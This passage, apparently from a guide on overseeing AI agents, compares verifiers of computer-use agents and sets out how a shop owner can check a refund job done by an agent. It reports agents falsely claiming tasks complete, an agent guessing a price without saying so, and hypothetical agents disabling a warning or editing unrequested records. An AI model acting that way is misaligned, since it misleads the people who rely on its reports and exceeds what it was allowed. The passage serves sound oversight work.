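Sun and colleagues compared this verifier with a judge that saw only the final screenshot and with a single checking program that a model wrote for each task. All three used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell gives the share of verdicts that were right, then the share of failed runs the check accepted:

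| Check | Android phone | OSWorld desktop | Scientific software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the final screenshot | 78.4% / 15.4% | 73.4% / 27.9% | 71.6% / 24.8% |
| Generated program | 82.4% / 16.9% | 75.9% / 25.9% | 76.9% / 21.7% |
| VeriCUA | 90.5% / 7.7% | 79.5% / 13.9% | 86.4% / 5.4% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports. But it also left 18% to 30% of runs undecided, which the table counts as rejections, and it accepted only 60% of the successful runs on the scientific software. The generated programs often did badly there because they looked for data in the wrong place. A program written by someone who knows the application should do better.

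Reading stored data did the most to increase how often the verifier could reach a verdict. On the phone tasks, it reached one in 45% of runs when it could see only the screen and in 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three of 41 failed runs in both cases. The benefit was smaller when the verifier had only a recording. On one large set of recorded runs, it was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% for a single reading by the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Live access therefore seems to matter more than the verifier's elaborate procedure.

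The other *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), mainly from Southwest Jiaotong University and Tsinghua University, inspects the machine only through its screen. It divides the work between two models. A small model, the Judge, writes three to five criteria and selects those that need another look. A separate agent, the Probe, then clicks and scrolls to find the evidence, for at most two rounds of 15 steps.

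The researchers trained the Judge by giving it 1 point for a correct verdict without the Probe and 0.7 for a correct verdict with it. The Judge lost 0.7 points for a wrong verdict without the Probe, 0.3 for a wrong verdict with it, and 1 for an unresolved case. Guessing from the screenshots is therefore worthwhile only when the Judge is likely to be right.

The trained Judge matched the benchmarks' own test programs in 82.0% of cases on OSWorld, 77.5% on a set of phone tasks and 62.75% on a set of web tasks. It averaged 74.1% across the three, compared with 68.7% for the much larger GPT-5.4, which was given examples but no training for the same role. Without the Probe, the Judge scored 74.1% on OSWorld. These figures do not show which VeriCUA is better, because the two papers used different runs and scored undecided cases differently.

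Much of the improvement came from telling the Probe where to look. In one case, an agent had to turn off a presentation program's Presenter Console. When the request named only the setting, the Probe took nine steps and never found it. When the Judge added that the setting was under "Options" in the "Tools" menu, the Probe found it in two steps.

A verifier can also combine these methods. Cui and colleagues' verifier starts with the final screenshot, looks at earlier ones if needed, and only then runs commands or clicks through the applications. It agreed with human labels on 92.9% of runs by the Claude agent, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that saw only the recording. It lost more accuracy without the mouse and keyboard than without commands, the opposite of what one might expect from Google's results. The best method probably depends on whether an application keeps its records where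 a command can read them.

An agent that inspects a live machine can also change it. Wang and colleagues told their Probe not to save, edit or delete anything. But even opening a menu changes the screen, so they recorded the correct outcome before the Probe began. Google's verifier can run only a fixed list of read-only commands, and the software compares the relevant files before and after. The verifier reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen. Cui and colleagues recommend giving a verifier limited permissions on a machine separate from the real one. The shop's verifier has to see the real accounts, so it should have a login that can view records but not edit them.

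### Conditions for the refund job

To show that nothing else changed, the owner needs earlier records to compare with the new ones. When making the backup, the owner also exports the accounting records and settings, and saves lists of existing refunds at the payment provider and of sent messages. A second export after the agent's work shows what the program has stored, even if the agent's screen shows something different. The desktop agent should not make either export.

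An ordinary program can then compare the two versions with the approved refund list:

| What to read | Condition | A mistake it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| New refunds in the accounting program | Each order on the approved list has exactly one, with the right customer, amount and currency | The agent typed an amount but did not save it |
| New refunds at the payment provider | Each refund in the accounting program has exactly one matching payment, and there are no others | The shop paid a customer twice |
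| All other accounting records | Nothing is new, changed or missing, except balances and totals, which differ by exactly the refunds | The agent overwrote a customer's address |
| Settings and user accounts | Nothing has changed | The agent turned off a warning that was in its way |
| Messages | Each refunded customer has exactly one, at the address on file, with the amount in the accounting program, and nobody else has one | A customer got another customer's message |

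The check has to compare individual refunds as well as totals. If the agent gives one customer 40 euros instead of 120 and another 120 instead of 40, the total is still right. Entries other people make during the job would appear as unexplained changes, which is another reason to keep those people out of the accounting program.

The program should run after the first batch of five refunds and again after the rest, while the messages are still drafts. The output might look like this:

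| Record | Approved refund | In the accounting program | Draft message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1001 | 120 | 120 | 120 | Pass |
| Order 1002 | 40 | None | 40 | Stop: no saved refund |
| Order 1004 | 75 | 75 and 75 | 75 | Stop: entered twice |
| Order 1005 | 60 | Could not read | 60 | Unknown: ask the owner |
| Customer 318 | None | New postal address | None | Stop: change not requested |

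The desktop agent's report could have been the same in every case. For order 1002, its last screenshot might have shown 40 in the right field. Because the messages have not gone out, the owner can correct these entries before any customer reads about a refund that does not exist. Once the messages are sent, the program compares the sent folder with the approved drafts. This comparison catches missing or repeated messages, but a message in the sent folder may not have reached the customer.

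If the accounting program cannot export its records, a second agent can open each one with the view-only login. Its instructions should include the exact place where the stored refund appears and a request to copy the amount, but not the expected amount. The comparison program can then check whether the amounts match, so the result does not depend on a model's judgment that the job is finished.

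## Deciding what a person must check

The shop's owner could look at all 200 refunds, but many people who use agents can't read everything their agents produce. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. At ten seconds a line, reading 15,000 lines would take about 42 hours. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

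*Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) calls the work of reviewing, repairing and integrating what an AI system produces the "oversight burden". If this work takes more time than the system saves, people would be faster without the system. Gəruslu suggests giving agents small tasks, setting aside a fixed amount of time for review, and having senior engineers check changes that affect security or the overall design. The article draws on only eight sources, mostly blog posts and similar accounts, so it describes the burden but doesn't measure it.

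### What happens to review when output doubles

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone has to accept. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026:

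| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Reviewers kept up mainly by approving more changes without comment.

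Yet the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature for the same project. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have had to undo more changes if thinner review had let through many badly broken ones. The automated reviewers may also have caught some errors that people used to catch.

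But a revert only records an error that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. Counting reverts misses bugs that developers fixed with new code, flaws nobody has found, and code that works but is hard to maintain. The researchers' measure of later bug fixes is rough because they could not link fixes to particular files. In the refund job, a customer who receives 24 euros too much may never complain, and the shop's records would then show no correction.

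Human review was already limited in many open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from agents, and 16% showed some human participation. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the share with human participation was almost the same, at 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's.

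The comments differed more. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. These figures omit people who read a change and approve it without comment, so the true share of human review is probably higher.

An agent's change may also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes there took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

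### Why people check less when a system is usually right

Even people with enough time tend to check a reliable system less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines automation complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, and missing failures as a result. Checking less can be sensible when a system improves, but it becomes complacency when the remaining errors are serious enough to justify more checking. In one experiment the article cites, people found fewer failures when the system was more reliable. Even with an unreliable system, they found fewer than people doing the task by hand.

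*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency appeared when other tasks competed for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. People also showed automation bias: they followed a system's wrong advice or overlooked a problem it failed to report. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, so telling the shop's owner to "check carefully" is unlikely to be enough.

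That review is older than today's AI agents, but a recent experiment found similar problems. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and in the other two passed the tests but contained an error. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

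Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%). When they submitted code that still contained a silent error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the supplied tests, for example by trying another input or asking the agent to look again. But only 35 cases included a check that was aimed at the task's requirements and produced evidence that could reveal the error. In five of those, the participant did not realize what the evidence meant.

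In one task, which resembles the refund job, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed this error 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the hardest error in the study. A person's chance of finding an error therefore depends heavily on whether a simple comparison exposes it.

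A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. Participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first half and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. Feedback may help more than practice alone, although some participants had also begun to suspect traps.

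### When a check is worth its cost

Because attention is limited, a person should spend it where it prevents the most loss. Let *p* be the chance that an item is wrong, *L* the loss that finding the error would prevent, *d* the chance that the person finds it, and *c* the cost of looking. A check is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Without a check, the average loss is *pL*. With a check, the person pays *c* and still loses *pL*(1 − *d*) on average, because some errors get through. The check saves money if *pLd* is larger than *c*.

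Suppose an item has a 4.5% chance of being wrong. That is about the risk that remains when work was 90% likely to be right and then passed the agent's own checks, if those checks are as good as in the terminal study. Suppose also that a look costs 10 euros of working time. The table shows the average saving if the person finds 70% of errors, and if they find only 39%, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues:

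| Loss from the error | Saving at 70% found | Saving at 39% found |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | €0.63 | €0.35 |
| €400 | €12.60 | €7.02 |
| €4,800 | €151.20 | €84.24 |

At 70%, the break-even point is about 317 euros, so the 10-euro check is worthwhile for a 400-euro error but not for a 20-euro one. At 39%, the break-even point rises to about 570 euros, and the check is no longer worthwhile for the 400-euro error.

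People probably overestimate *d*, since participants in the experiment were confident even when they had missed the error. A company can measure *d* by adding a few items with known errors to a reviewer's list, counting how many the reviewer finds, and removing them before anyone uses the list. The value of *d* may also fall as the list grows, so adding many low-value checks can make the important ones less reliable. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred check-ins at key milestones, which would leave more attention for each check-in.

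The loss should include every item that the same mistake affects. If all 200 customers paid 120 euros, the tax error costs 24 euros per refund and 4,800 euros across the whole list. A 10-euro check isn't worthwhile for a single refund, but it is well worth doing on the calculation used for all of them.

The chance of an error can change during a job. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to read a file because it has the wrong path. The supervisor must then decide whether to take over, check the agent's later claims more closely or let it continue. Since one wrong step often follows another, it makes sense to raise *p* after a visible error and not to lower it again after just one successful task.

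The rule compares average losses, which is reasonable for many small errors but less suitable for a loss the owner could not survive or repair, such as the deletion of all customer records. The owner should check any action that could cause such a loss, even if the estimated chance of an error is tiny, partly because that estimate is uncertain.

### Sampling the rest

Many items will not be worth checking individually. Checking a random sample of them can still show roughly how often they are wrong, which gives a better estimate of *p* than a guess.

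If 1% of a large set of items are wrong, the chance that *n* random items are all correct is 0.99ⁿ. At 299 items, this chance drops just below 5%. A person who checks 299 random items and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

This assumes that the person would notice every error in the sample. Someone who notices only 70% of errors would have to check 427 items and find no errors. For a small set such as the 200 refunds, the owner would have to check 155 and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than two are wrong, so it is easier to have a program compare them all.

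Random samples often miss rare, costly errors. Suppose agents make 10,000 payments, and five contain errors that cost 20,000 euros each. A random sample of 299 has only about a 14% chance of including any of the five. If it includes none, the company can correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of payments are wrong and still lose 100,000 euros.

The company should therefore check every item above a certain value, all unusual items (such as a payment to a new account), and a sample of the rest. Software other than the agent should draw the sample, because an agent that chooses the items may pick the ones it has already checked. The company should take a new sample when it changes the model or the instructions, since the old error rate may no longer apply.

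### What to show the person

A person can look at the full diff, the agent's summary, the tests that the maker and checker disagree about, or evidence for each requirement:

| What the person sees | Best use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full diff | Small changes, or changes to security and permissions | Actions that leave no trace in the files, and errors in long changes |
| Agent's summary | Finding out what the agent tried to do | Anything the agent misunderstood or left out |
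| Disputed tests | Settling what the specification means | Errors on which the maker and the checker agree |
| Evidence for each requirement | Accepting a finished result | Requirements that nobody wrote down |

Diffs get harder to use as changes grow. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of users had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across several files, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. But the users who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look. This does not show that reading diffs makes people careful, since careful people may read more diffs.

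A summary is quicker to read, but a bad step can go unnoticed in a sensible plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a desktop agent called Magentic-UI. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

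The researchers then showed finished tasks in three formats to 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

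A list of requirements can also create false confidence. In a third study, with 12 new people, the researchers added such a list to the agent's full record, with links to the evidence and a green check mark beside each requirement the agent appeared to have met. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the list and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it. The check marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly reported as complete still got one.

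Disputed tests give a person less to read, but programmers are not very good at judging them. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions for short functions. An assertion is a line of code stating what must be true of a result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not improve accuracy overall, and poor explanations made people more confident.

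Turning a disputed test into a question about a concrete case may therefore help. Someone who can't program can answer "This customer paid 120 euros. Should the refund be 120 or 144?" even if they can't read the line of code that tests the refund. Kaufman and colleagues did not test this format, but the refund task in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment shows how much a simple example can reveal.

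*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that research on how people review agents' code still gives little insight into how individual reviewers assess a change. The results so far suggest showing people evidence for each requirement, taken from a source other than the agent's report. For the refunds, the reviewer should see the amount charged next to the amount to refund, without a check mark. The reviewer should also see the agent's assumptions and be able to open the diff and full log if something looks wrong.

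### What the owner should check in the refund job

The owner should begin by comparing one ordinary refund with its original charge. The 24-euro difference for order 1001 is enough to reveal the tax error in the whole list.

The table applies the cost rule to this and other checks. It assumes that the owner's time is worth 30 euros an hour, and the percentages are invented estimates:

| What the owner looks at | Chance it is wrong | Loss if missed | Chance of finding the error | Average saving | Cost of looking |
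|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refund and its charge | 4.5% | €4,800 | 95% | €205.20 | €0.50 for one minute |
| The refund script | 4.5% | €4,800 | 40% | €86.40 | €15 for half an hour |
| Order 1003, which has no matching payment | 30% | €36 | 90% | €9.72 | €2.50 for five minutes |
| One ordinary refund that the comparison program has passed | 0.1% | €24 | 95% | €0.02 | €0.50 for one minute |

The owner should first do the quick check of comparing a refund with its charge, and then estimate the remaining risk again. The comparison reveals the tax error, so reading the script afterwards would save much less than the table indicates, although it would be worthwhile if no other check were available.

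One comparison cannot find errors that affect only certain orders, such as the forgotten partial refund from November. The comparison program from the earlier check covers all 200 orders, so the owner only has to look at the orders it flags, the largest refunds, and a few unusual orders that it passed. The owner also has to be sure of the refund rule in the contract, because if the rule is wrong, the program will miss the same mistake in all 200 orders.

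The owner also needs to read the customer messages, because the program that compares their amounts and addresses may miss an error in the wording, such as a promise that the money will arrive by tomorrow when the bank takes five days. If all the messages use the same text, the owner can find such an error by reading one draft.
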